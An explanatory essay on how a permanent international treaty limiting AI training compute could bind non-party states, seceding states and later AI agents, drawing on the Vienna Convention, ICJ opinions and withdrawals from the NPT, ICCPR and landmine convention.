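# How a Permanent Treaty Can Bind New States, Non-Parties and Later AI Agents

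## The outsiders a permanent treaty has to reach

A treaty is a written agreement between states under international law. With few exceptions, it binds only the states that agree to it. That is enough for most treaties. Two countries can run a trade agreement even if every other country ignores it. A permanent treaty, called "perpetual" in older texts, has no end date, and its makers intend no party ever to leave. If its purpose is to prevent something everywhere, such as the training of dangerous AI systems, its makers have to consider governments that refuse to join, countries that do not exist yet, and AI systems built after the treaty is signed.

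No AI treaty of this kind exists, though governments have begun to talk about one. In September 2026 Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the UN General Assembly that states should explore a framework convention on AI safeguards, as Garekar reported in *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (2026). That week more than 20 countries and the European Union signed a declaration calling for binding international oversight of the most advanced models. A framework convention mostly sets out principles and creates institutions, so Singapore's proposal falls short of a treaty that limits computing.

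### How a state becomes a party

The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) is the United Nations treaty that sets the rules for making treaties. It defines a party as a state that has consented to be bound by a treaty and for which the treaty is in force. A state that has ratified a treaty is therefore not yet a party if the treaty does not yet have the minimum number of members it needs to enter into force. Any state that is not a party to a treaty is called a third state, or non-party, to that treaty.

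The United Nations' *Treaty Handbook* (2012) describes the formal steps by which a state consents to a treaty. Usually a state signs first. For most treaties with many members, signature does not oblige the state to carry out the treaty. It obliges the state only to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, and the state can end that duty by making clear that it will not join. The state becomes bound by the treaty when it ratifies. The time between signature and ratification allows a government to win approval at home and pass the laws it needs. There is generally no deadline, and some states sign and never ratify, as the United States did with the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court. Even after the national parliament votes to approve a treaty, the head of state, head of government or foreign minister (or someone they authorise) has to sign an instrument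 of ratification. For treaties in the UN Secretary-General's keeping, the instrument takes effect only when it is deposited in New York.

A state that never signed a treaty can join by accession, which has the same legal effect as ratification but takes one step. According to the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms*, accession is possible only when the treaty provides for it or all the parties later agree to it. If a permanent treaty has no accession clause, a new state would therefore need every existing party's agreement to join. For a state that joins late, the treaty normally applies from the date of joining and does not cover events that ended before then.

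A state can also join a treaty but exclude or change certain provisions for itself by making a reservation. The Vienna Convention allows reservations unless the treaty forbids them or they are incompatible with its object and purpose. Drafters who want every state to join have a reason to tolerate them. In its advisory opinion *Reservations to the Convention on Genocide* (1951), the International Court of Justice noted that wide participation in such conventions had already led to more flexible practice. But reservations also mean that the parties are not all bound by the same provisions. Pavel (2025), in *The ethics of state consent to international law*, notes that the article of the Vienna Convention with the most reservations is the one on judicial settlement, arbitration and conciliation. China, Russia and Cuba are among the states with reservations to it. A long list of parties is therefore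 weak evidence that they all accept any one clause, especially one that sets up a court.

### Why the obligation rests on consent

A treaty binds only the states that have agreed to it, whereas a national statute also binds citizens who opposed it or were born after it passed. The International Court of Justice treated this principle of consent as settled law in its 1951 opinion, and Article 34 of the Vienna Convention applies it to third states. Crawford concludes in *Sources of International Law* that treaties as such are a source of obligation, not of rules of general application. On this account, 190 ratifications do not by themselves bind a 191st state.

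One reason to give every government a veto over its own obligations is that there is no world legislature, so the alternative would often be some states imposing rules on others. Pavel's account of the usual defence starts from the idea that a government is the best judge of which international rules serve its own citizens. On this view, if outsiders could override that judgement, they would also override the citizens' capacity to govern themselves. The legal scholar Samantha Besson adds that consent lets small and weak states resist domination by large ones.

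Requiring every state's consent makes it harder to solve problems that need every state's cooperation. Pavel cites Andrew Guzman, who thinks the present system is biased towards the status quo, and Nico Krisch, who thinks it is badly suited to providing global public goods (benefits that every state enjoys whether or not it contributed). Pavel goes further, arguing that sovereignty itself needs some rules that bind without consent, because a state's freedom to act is not worth much when every other state has the same unlimited freedom and may use it against that state.

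That is an argument for changing the law. Pavel lists only a few ways in which a state can acquire duties it did not choose under current law, including decisions of the UN Security Council, customary law (rules arising from a general practice that states accept as law) and peremptory norms (rules from which no state may depart, even by treaty). Anyone drafting a permanent treaty today has to start from consent and work out what the exceptions allow.

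### Three kinds of outsider

The simplest outsider is an existing state that could ratify the treaty but has decided not to. Under the pacta tertiis rule, a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a third state without its consent.

A state founded later had no chance to consent or refuse when the others did. It may come into being on land where the treaty already applied, with licensed laboratories and resident inspectors on it. It can accede like any other state, but it may also inherit its predecessor's obligations, which lawyers treat as a separate matter. *Consenting Is Not Willing* quotes a passage from a case involving Serbia that describes ratification or accession as a simple act of will by the state, and succession as the recognition of legal consequences that flow from circumstances already in place. Lawyers have long disputed whether those consequences include being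 bound from the first day.

A permanent treaty also has to reach actors that are not states, such as companies, armed groups and AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue goals and act with little step-by-step instruction. The Vienna Convention covers treaties between states and affirms that every state has the capacity to make them. It leaves room for agreements with "other subjects of international law", but no AI system has that standing today, so an agent cannot sign, ratify or accede to a treaty, or enter a reservation.

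Treaty-makers normally reach private actors through the state where they are located, since a treaty binds each party in respect of its entire territory unless the parties intend otherwise. This works fairly well for a factory, which stays in one place where an inspector can find it. *How to Count AIs* explains why AI agents are harder to reach this way: they have no bodies, they can copy themselves, split and merge, and what looks like one agent is often several instances running on more than one model. Some agents will also work for governments. *Treaty-Following AI* considers agreements on advanced AI between states that deploy such agents themselves, and lists among the obstacles how intrusive it would be to monitor what each state directs its agents to do.

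### Why a single outsider can matter

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's concept of a singleton offers a demanding standard for how complete a treaty's coverage has to be. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency could prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, whether internal or external, and exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A democratic world republic could qualify, as could a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine or a self-enforcing moral code that everyone followed. A treaty whose institutions had these powers would presumably qualify as well.

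According to Bostrom, a government ruling the whole Earth would not be a singleton if there were independent space colonies or alien civilisations within reach. Yet many singletons could coexist in the universe if they were too far apart to affect one another. The test is therefore whether anybody outside can affect those inside, regardless of how many people or states are inside. A treaty with 190 parties fails this test if a single non-party can build the most advanced AI. A non-party with no chips and no engineers would not make the treaty fail, though over a very long period that could change.

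Bostrom thought a singleton, once formed, "might be perpetually stable" if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies developed so that it could stop internal challengers from emerging. No treaty secretariat has ever had nearly that much control. His claim also doesn't support the permanence of a treaty with a capable outsider, because such a treaty isn't a singleton. Its parties still face an arms race, which a singleton is supposed to solve, and they have a growing reason to cheat or leave if the outsider pulls ahead.

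A treaty can survive and be worth having even when a capable state stays outside it, as the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) counts 191 states that have joined. India and Pakistan never did, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. All three have nuclear weapons. The treaty is still in force, and most of its members have never built a bomb, but its supporters cannot say that it covers everyone who matters, because even one capable outsider makes that claim false.

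### The example treaty

It helps to have one treaty on which to try every method of reaching outsiders. The example treaty is invented. It has 190 parties, no end date and no withdrawal clause, and its four clauses are these:

1. No AI training above a fixed amount of computing without a licence.
2. Each party admits the treaty's inspectors.
3. Each party pays a share of the budget.
4. Each party accepts the rulings of the treaty's court.

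Clause 1 is close to existing proposals. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, four of which specify a limit on training in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations the training uses. All four would ban training above a threshold, which ranges from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. Three also set a lower threshold, between 10²² and 10²⁵ FLOP, above which training would need a licence or monitoring, as it does under clause 1.

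*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft with a ban at 10²⁴ operations and monitoring from 10²², notes that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would take about a week to perform 10²² operations. At that rate, 1,600 of them would reach the banned level in about a week. A medium-sized company could own that many, so a capable outsider, such as State A in the list below, does not have to be a great power.

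The drafters chose to limit computing because it is relatively easy to define and measure, though they would have preferred to limit what the trained system can do. They based their judgement of safe amounts on the algorithms of mid-2025 and expected to adjust the thresholds. A fixed amount in a permanent treaty would go out of date, but the example keeps it fixed for simplicity.

The other three clauses are included because they differ in kind from the first. Any state can comply with clause 1 without dealing with the treaty's institutions, by not training large models. Admitting inspectors, paying into the budget and obeying the court all require dealing with those institutions, so a method that extends clause 1 to an outsider may not extend the other three.

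There are four outsiders:

- **State A** existed when the others made the treaty and never joined.
- **State B** secedes from a party in year 30.
- **Agent C** is the work of another AI, which builds it on a party's territory in year 40.
- **Agent D** runs on servers in State A.

C and D might be identical software, but C's servers are on land where a party has promised to enforce the treaty, while D's are where nobody has made that promise. No human built C, so there may be no obvious person to hold to the licensing rule.

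### Bound, made to comply, fairly bound

If the parties control the supply of advanced chips and refuse to sell any to State A, and State A therefore trains nothing above the limit, it complies with clause 1 without a legal duty to do so. North Korea may be the reverse case. Some states have not recognised its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and if they are right, it has remained bound by the treaty while holding nuclear weapons. Enforcement can also depend on who the offender is. Pavel observes that the Security Council has enforced rulings of the International Court of Justice against Libya and Nigeria but not against the United States.

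Fairness is separate from both legal obligation and compliance. In year 60 State B might be legally bound by clause 3 and paying in full, while its citizens complain, perhaps with reason, that other people fixed their share before their country existed. Proof of consent would not necessarily answer that complaint. Besson accepts that no state can be bound by international law without its consent, but argues that consent neither makes the law valid nor gives it legitimate authority.

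Someone who says the treaty "covers" State B could mean that State B is legally bound, that it is made to comply, or that binding it is fair. Each claim needs different evidence, and the following sections treat them separately.

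## Preventing parties from leaving

A party that withdraws from a treaty becomes a third state, with the same legal freedom as State A. Before the drafters of a permanent treaty look for ways to bind outsiders, they have to decide whether parties may leave and, if not, how the parties can change the rules.

### What "permanent" can mean in law

Under the United Nations' Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a party can leave a treaty only on the treaty's own terms or on a ground in the Convention. The broadest ground is in Article 54, which allows the parties to release one party or end the treaty at any time if they all consent. Drafters cannot remove that power, because a clause stating that the treaty shall never end is itself part of the treaty, and the parties can agree to delete it. Under Article 59, they can also end the treaty by all concluding a later one on the same subject,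 if they intend it to replace the first.

At most, then, a drafter can prevent parties from leaving unilaterally. This is still a strong constraint with 190 parties, because all of them would have to agree to end the example treaty, and each state that joins adds another veto.

A single party can still invoke a few grounds, of which breach should worry the drafters most. Under Article 60, a material breach is either a repudiation of the treaty that the Convention does not permit, or the violation of a provision essential to the treaty's purpose. The other parties can then terminate the treaty, but only unanimously. A single party can suspend the treaty for itself if the breach radically changes the position of every party. A secret training run far above the limit in clause 1 would probably do that, since each party held back on the understanding that the others would too. One violation could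 therefore give 189 states a lawful reason to stop observing the limit. The treaty's own provisions on breach take precedence over Article 60, so the drafters could require the other parties to keep to the limit while they deal with the violator, though this would leave them bound while the violator pulls ahead.

Article 61, on impossibility, applies only when something indispensable to the treaty, such as a dam, has permanently disappeared. The example treaty depends on no such object. Article 62, on a fundamental change of circumstances, is more promising for a government that wants to leave. The government has to show that the parties did not foresee the change, that the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and that the change radically transforms the obligations still to be performed. If by year 25 an ordinary school computer can exceed the limit in clause 1, a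 rule that once concerned a few dozen laboratories would require licences for classrooms, and a party might have a case. But people who draft AI agreements already expect chips and algorithms to improve. If they record that expectation in the text, a party would struggle to argue that the improvement was unforeseen.

Even unanimous parties cannot keep a treaty in force if it conflicts with a peremptory norm. Article 53 makes such a treaty void from the start, and under Article 64 a new peremptory norm ends any existing treaty that conflicts with it. A licensing rule is unlikely to conflict with such a norm, but a clause authorising the parties to bomb unlicensed data centres in State A might, because international lawyers widely regard the ban on aggression as peremptory. Where Article 53 applies, the Convention does not let the parties remove the offending clause and keep the rest, so one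 enforcement provision could void the whole treaty.

### Saying nothing about exit

Neither the example treaty nor the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the UN's main treaty on civil liberties, has a withdrawal clause. Under Article 56 of the Vienna Convention, a party cannot leave such a treaty unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave. A party that is allowed to leave must give 12 months' notice.

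North Korea tried to leave the covenant on 23 August 1997, two days after a UN human rights body criticised it in a resolution. Its foreign minister wrote that it was exercising a right of self-defence, which no international rule on withdrawal could restrict. The United Nations' *Notification de la République populaire démocratique de Corée* (1997) includes the UN lawyers' reply. They applied Article 56 of the Vienna Convention as customary law, because North Korea had not joined that convention, and looked for signs of what the covenant's drafters had intended. One article of the covenant lets a state withdraw its acceptance of complaints by other states. The Optional Protocol, which the same negotiators produced alongside the covenant, has an exit clause, and so does the convention on racial discrimination from the year before. These provisions suggest that the negotiators did not simply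 forget to include an exit clause in the covenant. The lawyers concluded that North Korea could leave only if every party consented.

The Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the covenant, reaches the same conclusion in *General Comment 26 (61)*. It also reasons that the rights belong to the people living in the territory, so a government cannot take them away by withdrawing, and the people keep them even if the government changes or the state breaks up.

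The covenant has had some success in keeping parties from leaving. Evatt (1998), in *Democratic People's Republic of Korea and the ICCPR*, recalls that the Netherlands considered leaving after two Human Rights Committee decisions in 1987 that would have forced it to change its social security laws. Its lawyers advised that it could not leave, and it dropped the idea. North Korea went further and announced its withdrawal. At that time, it had still not submitted a report due in 1987, despite 17 reminders. It eventually sent one, along with a delegation to discuss it, and the Human Rights Committee (2001) welcomed the chance to resume the dialogue after more than 17 years. That North Korea was again dealing with the Committee as a party is evidence about its legal status, but tells us little about whether North Koreans had the rights in the covenant.

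A party that wanted to leave the example treaty would have better arguments than North Korea had. Clause 1 doesn't give individual residents rights in the way the covenant does, so the Committee's further reason would be hard to apply. The UN lawyers also cited an early draft of Article 56 whose author, Humphrey Waldock, had listed the kinds of treaty a party should be able to leave, including treaties for technical cooperation and for judicial settlement. Clause 4 sets up a court, so a party could argue that the example treaty belongs on that list. A right to withdraw under Article 56 normally covers the whole treaty, so a party that won this argument could escape the training limit too.

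The drafters can avoid most of this by writing "no party may withdraw" instead of leaving withdrawal unmentioned. They could also copy the covenant's structure and move the court into a separate protocol that a party may leave. Evatt notes that Jamaica and Trinidad and Tobago both used the Optional Protocol's exit clause. Both states left the complaints procedure for individuals but remained parties to the covenant. Clause 2 could not go into an optional protocol, because without inspectors nobody could check compliance with clause 1.

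### No end date, with an emergency exit

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970 for an initial 25 years. After that, a majority of its parties could extend it for a fixed period or indefinitely, and in May 1995 they extended it indefinitely without a vote. States could therefore join without committing permanently, and had 25 years to see how the treaty worked before they made it open-ended.

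Although the treaty's duration is indefinite, Article X still lets a party leave if the party itself decides that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must give three months' notice to the other parties and the UN Security Council and describe the events.

North Korea gave notice of its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in March 1993 and suspended the notice a day before it would have taken effect. On 10 January 2003 it ended the suspension and announced that its withdrawal would take effect the next day, on the grounds that only one day of the notice period was left. Governments have disagreed ever since about whether a state can pause and resume the notice period, and the parties have never settled the question. In October 2006, after North Korea's first nuclear test, the Security Council demanded that it retract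 its withdrawal, but it did not.

In the treaty's first fifty years no other party gave notice, which suggests that an emergency withdrawal clause does not by itself lead most parties to leave. But such a clause fails in the most important case, because the party with the strongest reason to leave is the one about to build the weapon. Under a clause like Article X in the example treaty, a party could cite rapid progress in State A as its extraordinary event, and the claim might well be true. The drafters could make leaving harder by having the treaty's court decide whether the events qualify, or by continuing to inspect any chips the state acquired while it was a party. A government that believes its survival is at stake may ignore both measures, but it would then be openly breaking the treaty, and the other parties would have clearer grounds to respond.

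### Leaving on ordinary notice

Many treaties let a party leave for any reason. Parties to the 1997 Ottawa Convention on landmines promise "never under any circumstances" to use anti-personnel mines, and the convention has unlimited duration. Yet a party can leave on six months' notice if it explains why. The one real restriction, described in *Legality and Reality* (Delval and Rogers, 2026), is that a state in an armed conflict remains bound until the conflict ends.

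Between June and August 2025, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland all gave notice that they would leave the Mine Ban Treaty, citing Russia's invasion of Ukraine. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) describes this as the largest number of exits from a humanitarian disarmament treaty. The Baltic states' withdrawals took effect first, according to the mine-clearance charity MAG, and *Ban lifted* (Euromaidan Press, 2026) reports that Finland's followed in January. Lithuania had already left the convention on cluster munitions, a step that ReliefWeb described as unprecedented. *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported in November that the United States has left the Paris Agreement and is due to leave the wider UN climate convention.

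| State | Treaty | Exit takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Lithuania | Cluster munitions convention | March 2025 |
| Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania | Landmine convention | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | Landmine convention | 10 January 2026 |
| United States | Paris Agreement | 27 January 2026 |
| Poland | Landmine convention | 20 February 2026 |
| United States | UN climate convention | due in 2027 |

The wartime restriction seems to have hastened withdrawals from the landmine treaty. Ukraine was already at war and could not withdraw, and Delval and Rogers think this helps explain why its neighbours left while they still lawfully could. A rule that locks parties in during an emergency gives them a reason to leave before one begins. A similar rule in an AI treaty, such as one that blocked withdrawal during an international AI crisis, would probably have the same effect.

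In July 2025 Ukraine tried another way out by notifying the UN that it was suspending the convention, arguing that nobody could have foreseen its present circumstances when it joined. Delval and Rogers think this argument is hard to sustain as a claim of fundamental change under Article 62, because the convention's purpose is to restrain the use of mines in war. Abramson reports that the other parties rejected the suspension in December 2025. Ukraine has still used mines, according to the campaigners' annual survey, reported in ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). It is legally bound by the convention but not complying with it, much as North Korea was under the covenant.

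The convention has survived the exit of five states. It had 166 parties before they left and has 162 now, including Lebanon, which joined in the meantime. The five must still follow any customary rules that bind every state in war. A treaty that is easy to leave can also be easy to rejoin. The United States first left the Paris Agreement in 2020 and rejoined within four months.

A brief withdrawal would undermine a training limit more than it would an emissions limit. A few years of one country's extra emissions add to a problem that builds up over decades, whereas a prohibited training run could take about a week. If the example treaty had the landmine convention's exit clause, a party could spend its six months' notice building a data centre, train a prohibited model in the first week after its exit, and rejoin by the end of the month, still holding the model.

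### Changing a treaty that nobody can leave

Governments may decline to join a treaty they can never leave. Estonia, Latvia and Finland all joined the landmine convention while Russia remained outside it, and it is at least doubtful that they would have done so if they could not withdraw. The covenant is evidence against this, since it had 140 parties by 1998 without any exit clause. But the covenant does little to a government that ignores it, as North Korea's missing reports showed, and a state has less to fear from being locked into weak obligations. The example treaty has inspectors, a budget and a court, so its drafters should expect more resistance.

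A treaty without exit also needs a way to change, because a fixed limit on computing power will go out of date while the treaty remains in force. The limit stops protecting anyone once better algorithms can produce dangerous systems below it, and governments will probably stop enforcing it once ordinary computers exceed it.

The Vienna Convention's default rules on amendment do not solve this, because the parties would need a single limit and the rules can leave them with two. Under Article 40, an amendment binds only the parties that accept it. Suppose 150 parties agree to lower the limit from 10²⁴ operations to 10²³ and 40 refuse. The 40 keep the old limit, and dealings between the two groups stay under the old text. If State B accedes later without stating a preference, it becomes a party to the amended treaty in relation to the 150 and to the original treaty in relation to the 40.

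Article 40 applies only where the treaty does not provide otherwise, so the drafters can let a majority bind everyone. Under the UN Charter, an amendment takes effect for all members once two thirds of them have adopted and ratified it, including the five permanent members of the Security Council. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, offers a closer model. If its parties try and fail to reach consensus, they can tighten the limits on chemicals the protocol already controls by a two-thirds vote. That majority must include most of the developed and most of the developing countries voting. The new limits bind every party, including those that voted against them. Adding a new chemical still requires an amendment that each state ratifies for itself.

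A dissenting party in such a system has still consented to the amendment procedure, which is enough under the law of treaties. In most treaties, it can also leave if it finds the result intolerable. The UN Charter has no withdrawal clause, but the conference that drafted it in 1945 recorded an understanding that a member need not stay if an amendment changed its rights and obligations in a way it could not accept. A treaty that combined majority amendment with a complete ban on exit would therefore be more restrictive than the UN's founders intended the Charter to be. The drafters of the example treaty could make it less restrictive by letting the majority change only the number in clause 1, within a range set by the treaty, and requiring every party's consent for any other change.

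## Binding an existing state that has not joined

Locking 190 parties into the example treaty does not bind State A, which never joined. Under the pacta tertiis rule, a treaty can never by its own force create obligations for an outsider. The rule began as a Roman maxim about private contracts. *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties* (1966), the draft that became the Vienna Convention, also bases it on the sovereignty and independence of states. The members of the International Law Commission, the UN body of lawyers that wrote the draft, all agreed on the rule but disagreed about whether a treaty can by its own force give an outsider rights.

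The United States and the Netherlands both claimed the island of Palmas. The American claim came from Spain, whose title to the Philippines other powers had recognised by treaty. In 1928 the arbitrator, Max Huber, held that those treaties could not bind the Netherlands, which was not a party to them.

### Accepting one clause without joining

A third state can still choose to take on a treaty obligation. Under Article 35 of the United Nations' Vienna Convention, the parties must intend the provision to create the obligation, and the third state must expressly accept it in writing. The Commission's draft required only express acceptance, and the conference that adopted the Convention added the requirement that it be in writing. In effect, the third state is bound by a second, smaller agreement with the parties. For example, State A could accept clause 1, the training limit, by letter and remain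 outside the rest of the treaty.

The leading case on how far such an acceptance goes concerns the countryside around Geneva. Treaties of 1815 and 1816 kept French and Sardinian customs posts back from the Swiss border, so that farmers in these "free zones" could trade with the city without crossing a customs line on their own side. By 1919 France, which had acquired the Sardinian part, wanted its customs posts at the border and proposed that the Treaty of Versailles declare the old arrangement out of date.

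Switzerland would not be a party to that treaty, so France asked for its assent. The Swiss government first asked France to leave the free zones out of the treaty. On 5 May 1919 it accepted a revised text, Article 435, but wrote that its acceptance did not mean it agreed to abolish the zones. France replied that it kept the right to move its customs line. The drafters annexed both notes to the treaty.

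The two governments then negotiated a convention that would have abolished the zones in return for compensation, but Swiss voters rejected it on 18 February 1923. The French parliament had passed a law two days earlier to move the customs posts to the border, and France put the law into effect that November. Switzerland protested, and the dispute went to the Permanent Court of International Justice (PCIJ), the forerunner of the International Court of Justice.

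The PCIJ ruled against France in *Free Zones of Upper Savoy and the District of Gex* (1932). It found that Article 435 did not abolish the zones and only left France and Switzerland to settle the matter between themselves. The court added that even if the article had abolished them, it would have bound Switzerland only as far as Switzerland had accepted it, and only the note of 5 May determined how far that was. The French reply could not change the Swiss conditions, because the acceptance was Switzerland's own unilateral act. The court gave France until the start of 1934 to pull its customs line back.

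If State A accepted clause 1 "except for the ministry of defence", the parties could reject the offer, but they could not accept it and ignore the exception.

### Rights, and who can take them back

Granting a right requires much less from the third state than imposing an obligation does. Under Article 36, the parties must intend to give the right to the third state, to a group it belongs to, or to all states. The third state must assent, but its assent is presumed unless it indicates otherwise or the treaty provides differently. The Commission explained the difference by noting that a state can always decline to use a right, so nobody can effectively impose one on it. The presumption is also convenient because, when a treaty opens a river to ships of every nation, a government does not have to accept the right in writing before its ships can use the river.

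A treaty may attach conditions to a right it gives a non-party. Article 35 of the UN Charter lets a non-member bring a dispute to the Security Council or the General Assembly, but only if it first accepts the Charter's duty to settle that dispute peacefully. The drafters of the example treaty could similarly offer State A technical help on condition that it observes the training limit. State A would have a reason to comply, but it could lawfully give up the help and exceed the limit.

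Careless wording can let outsiders claim a treaty's benefits without its burdens. The 1982 Law of the Sea Convention sometimes refers to "all states", and the lawyer Luke Lee argued that non-parties could claim some of its rights on that basis. Schweisfurth (1985), in *International Treaties and Third States*, found the argument contrived. States had negotiated the convention as a package and banned reservations, so Schweisfurth thought they could hardly have meant to let outsiders choose only the parts they liked. The PCIJ had already warned in the Free Zones case against lightly presuming that states intended to give an outsider an actual right. Drafters can avoid the argument by writing "parties" instead of "all states" when a provision is meant only for parties.

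Under Article 37, the parties can withdraw a right they have given a third state unless there is proof that they meant it to be irrevocable without that state's consent. An earlier draft protected the third state more strongly, but several governments objected that it gave outsiders a veto over the treaty. An obligation is harder to undo, because ending or changing it requires the consent of both the parties and the third state, unless they have agreed otherwise.

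Once State A has accepted clause 1, it cannot drop the obligation on its own, so it is bound about as firmly as a party. But if the parties later vote to lower the limit, the old limit still applies to State A until it agrees to the new one. The parties should therefore insist that State A also accept future changes to the limit in its letter.

### Imposing terms on an aggressor

Article 75 of the Vienna Convention leaves room for one kind of obligation without ordinary consent. The Convention does not affect obligations that an aggressor state incurs from measures taken in conformity with the UN Charter. Two members of the Commission, Grigory Tunkin and Manfred Lachs, suggested the provision with the Allied agreements on defeated Germany in mind, especially the Potsdam Agreement of 1945.

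Schweisfurth doubted that Potsdam was an example. In its text, the Allies agreed on their own policy towards Germany and did not impose duties on Germany. He also reported Philippe Cahier's view that Article 75 barely departs from the requirement of consent, because an aggressor that belongs to the UN accepted the Charter's enforcement measures when it joined.

Article 75 would not apply to State A even if it trained a model a thousand times over the limit, because the article covers aggressor states and aggression means the use of armed force. The parties also cannot bind State A by threatening to attack it. Under Article 52, a treaty is void if a state agreed to it because of a threat or use of force that violated the UN Charter, and the same would presumably apply to a letter accepting clause 1.

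### Treaties said to bind everyone

States respect some treaties they never signed. An 1888 convention opened the Suez Canal to ships of all countries, and an 1856 treaty barred Russia from fortifying the Åland Islands in the Baltic. In 1959 twelve states signed the Antarctic Treaty, which bans military bases on the continent. Some lawyers hold that treaties like these create an objective regime, a status for a place that all states must respect.

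Humphrey Waldock, who prepared the Commission's drafts in the 1960s, proposed an article on objective regimes. It treated a state outside the treaty as having accepted the regime if that state failed to object within a set number of years. It also required the state with authority over the territory to be a party or give its consent. Some members of the Commission thought objective regimes were a real category of treaty and deserved their own rule. Others thought that the provision on rights for all states, together with customary law, already explained every example. The Commission dropped the article because it expected that governments might not accept a rule letting treaties create such regimes directly.

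That left three main explanations of why outsiders have to respect these regimes, and State A's position differs under each:

- **Public authority.** The states with the greatest responsibility for a place can settle its status on behalf of everyone. If this is right, State A's objection makes no difference.
- **Acquiescence.** Each outsider is bound because it recognised the regime or stayed silent when it should have protested. State A can then stay free by protesting early.
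- **Custom.** The treaty's content has become customary law, which has its own tests and its own way out for states that object.

Schweisfurth thought that all the sound explanations rest on consent. He relied on Cahier, who had found only two cases, the Åland Islands and Namibia, where anybody had used the idea that a treaty can affect non-parties without their consent. In the Åland case, a League of Nations panel of jurists decided in 1920 that newly independent Finland had to respect the 1856 treaty's ban on fortifying the islands, and that Sweden could insist on the ban even though it had not signed the treaty. Cahier thought the rules on state succession could explain this decision, and that the judges in the Namibia case did not need the idea.

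Later writers are less sure that consent explains everything. *Treaties Establishing Objective Regimes* argues that such treaties can affect outsiders even where they do not state customary law, though the outsiders never become parties. *Le traité sur l'Antarctique comme traité objectif* combines the explanations. It redefines an objective treaty as one whose parties can enforce it indirectly, by using lawful means to persuade outsiders not to endanger the regime.

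Malaysia's dealings with Antarctica fit that description better than the public-authority theory. From the early 1980s, Malaysia argued at the UN that a small group of countries had no right to run the continent for everyone else. The parties kept the treaty going, made some of its workings more open, and waited. Malaysia joined in 2011 without having to concede that the treaty had bound it all along.

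None of this helps much with State A's data centres. In the classic examples, the state that controlled the canal or the islands had agreed to the restrictions, or had taken over the territory from a state that had. Schweisfurth says, for example, that other countries cannot set up a regime for the Panama Canal without Panama. The parties could perhaps create an objective regime banning large training runs in Antarctica, but not in State A's own territory.

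Some Soviet lawyers claimed more broadly that the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the 1963 treaty banning most nuclear tests bound every state because world peace depended on them. Supporters of an AI treaty would be tempted to make the same argument. Schweisfurth accepted that a single state outside such a treaty could defeat its purpose, but replied that this is a reason to want a universal rule and does not show that one exists. The Soviet argument would also bind outside states to the treaties' minor clauses, which nobody regards as essential to peace.

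### An organisation that outsiders have to recognise

In September 1948 an armed group in Jerusalem murdered Folke Bernadotte, the UN's mediator in Palestine. The General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether the UN could itself claim compensation from a state responsible for such an injury. Israel was not yet a member, so the judges also had to decide whether a non-member could reject the claim by arguing that the UN had no legal existence in relation to it.

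The International Court of Justice held in *Reparation for Injuries Suffered in the Service of the United Nations* (1949) that fifty states, representing "the vast majority of the members of the international community", had the power to create an organisation with objective international personality, meaning that it existed in law even for states that had not recognised it. The judges agreed unanimously that the UN could claim against a non-member for damage to itself. By 11 votes to 4, they held that it could also claim for the harm to the victim or his family. Israel, which had joined the UN by then, paid it $54,628 in 1950.

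The judges gave this part of their opinion only a few lines, and Schweisfurth objected that a large number of founders is not a legal argument. States have no duty to recognise one another, so he found it odd that they should have to recognise an organisation other states had made. He pointed to the socialist governments that refused for years to recognise the European Economic Community. That example is weak evidence against the opinion, because the Community had only a few members and the judges had relied on most of the world's states belonging to the UN.

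An inspectorate founded by 190 states would have a better claim to recognition than the UN had in 1949. If State A's agents injured one of its inspectors, the inspectorate could probably demand compensation. But the 1949 opinion deals with who may bring a claim. The judges assumed that the state had broken some obligation and did not say where a non-member's obligation would come from. They also noted that no claim can go before an international tribunal without the consent of the states concerned. State A would have to accept that the inspectorate exists but would not have to let its inspectors in.

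A treaty body can still request information from non-parties, even though it cannot command them. Under the 1961 drugs convention, an international board asks non-parties to estimate their drug needs. It can also ask a government to explain why its territory has become a centre of the drug trade, and bring the matter to the other states' attention if the answer is unsatisfactory. As Schweisfurth notes, the convention puts no duty on non-parties. An AI treaty's secretariat could similarly ask State A about its largest training runs and, if State A did not reply, publish that fact.

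### Orders from the Security Council

Nearly every state has joined the UN Charter, under which a small group of governments can give it new obligations. Under Article 25, member states agree to carry out the decisions of the Security Council, which has fifteen members, five of them permanent. Under Article 103, obligations under the Charter prevail over those in any other agreement.

Libya's 1992 case at the International Court of Justice shows how Article 103 works. Britain and the United States wanted Libya to hand over two men suspected of bombing an airliner over Lockerbie. Libya relied on a convention on aircraft sabotage that allowed it to try them itself. After the Security Council ordered Libya to comply with the demands, the Court declined to protect Libya, on the provisional view that the order took priority over the convention. Similarly, if the Council ordered State A to limit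 AI training, State A could not avoid the order by relying on a joint training agreement with another country.

Article 2(6) of the UN Charter requires the UN to ensure that non-members act in accordance with the Charter's principles so far as peace and security require. Schweisfurth reads this as a duty on the UN alone. Whether the article also binds non-members rarely matters, because the UN has 193 members. But Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, is not a member, and most governments do not recognise it as a state.

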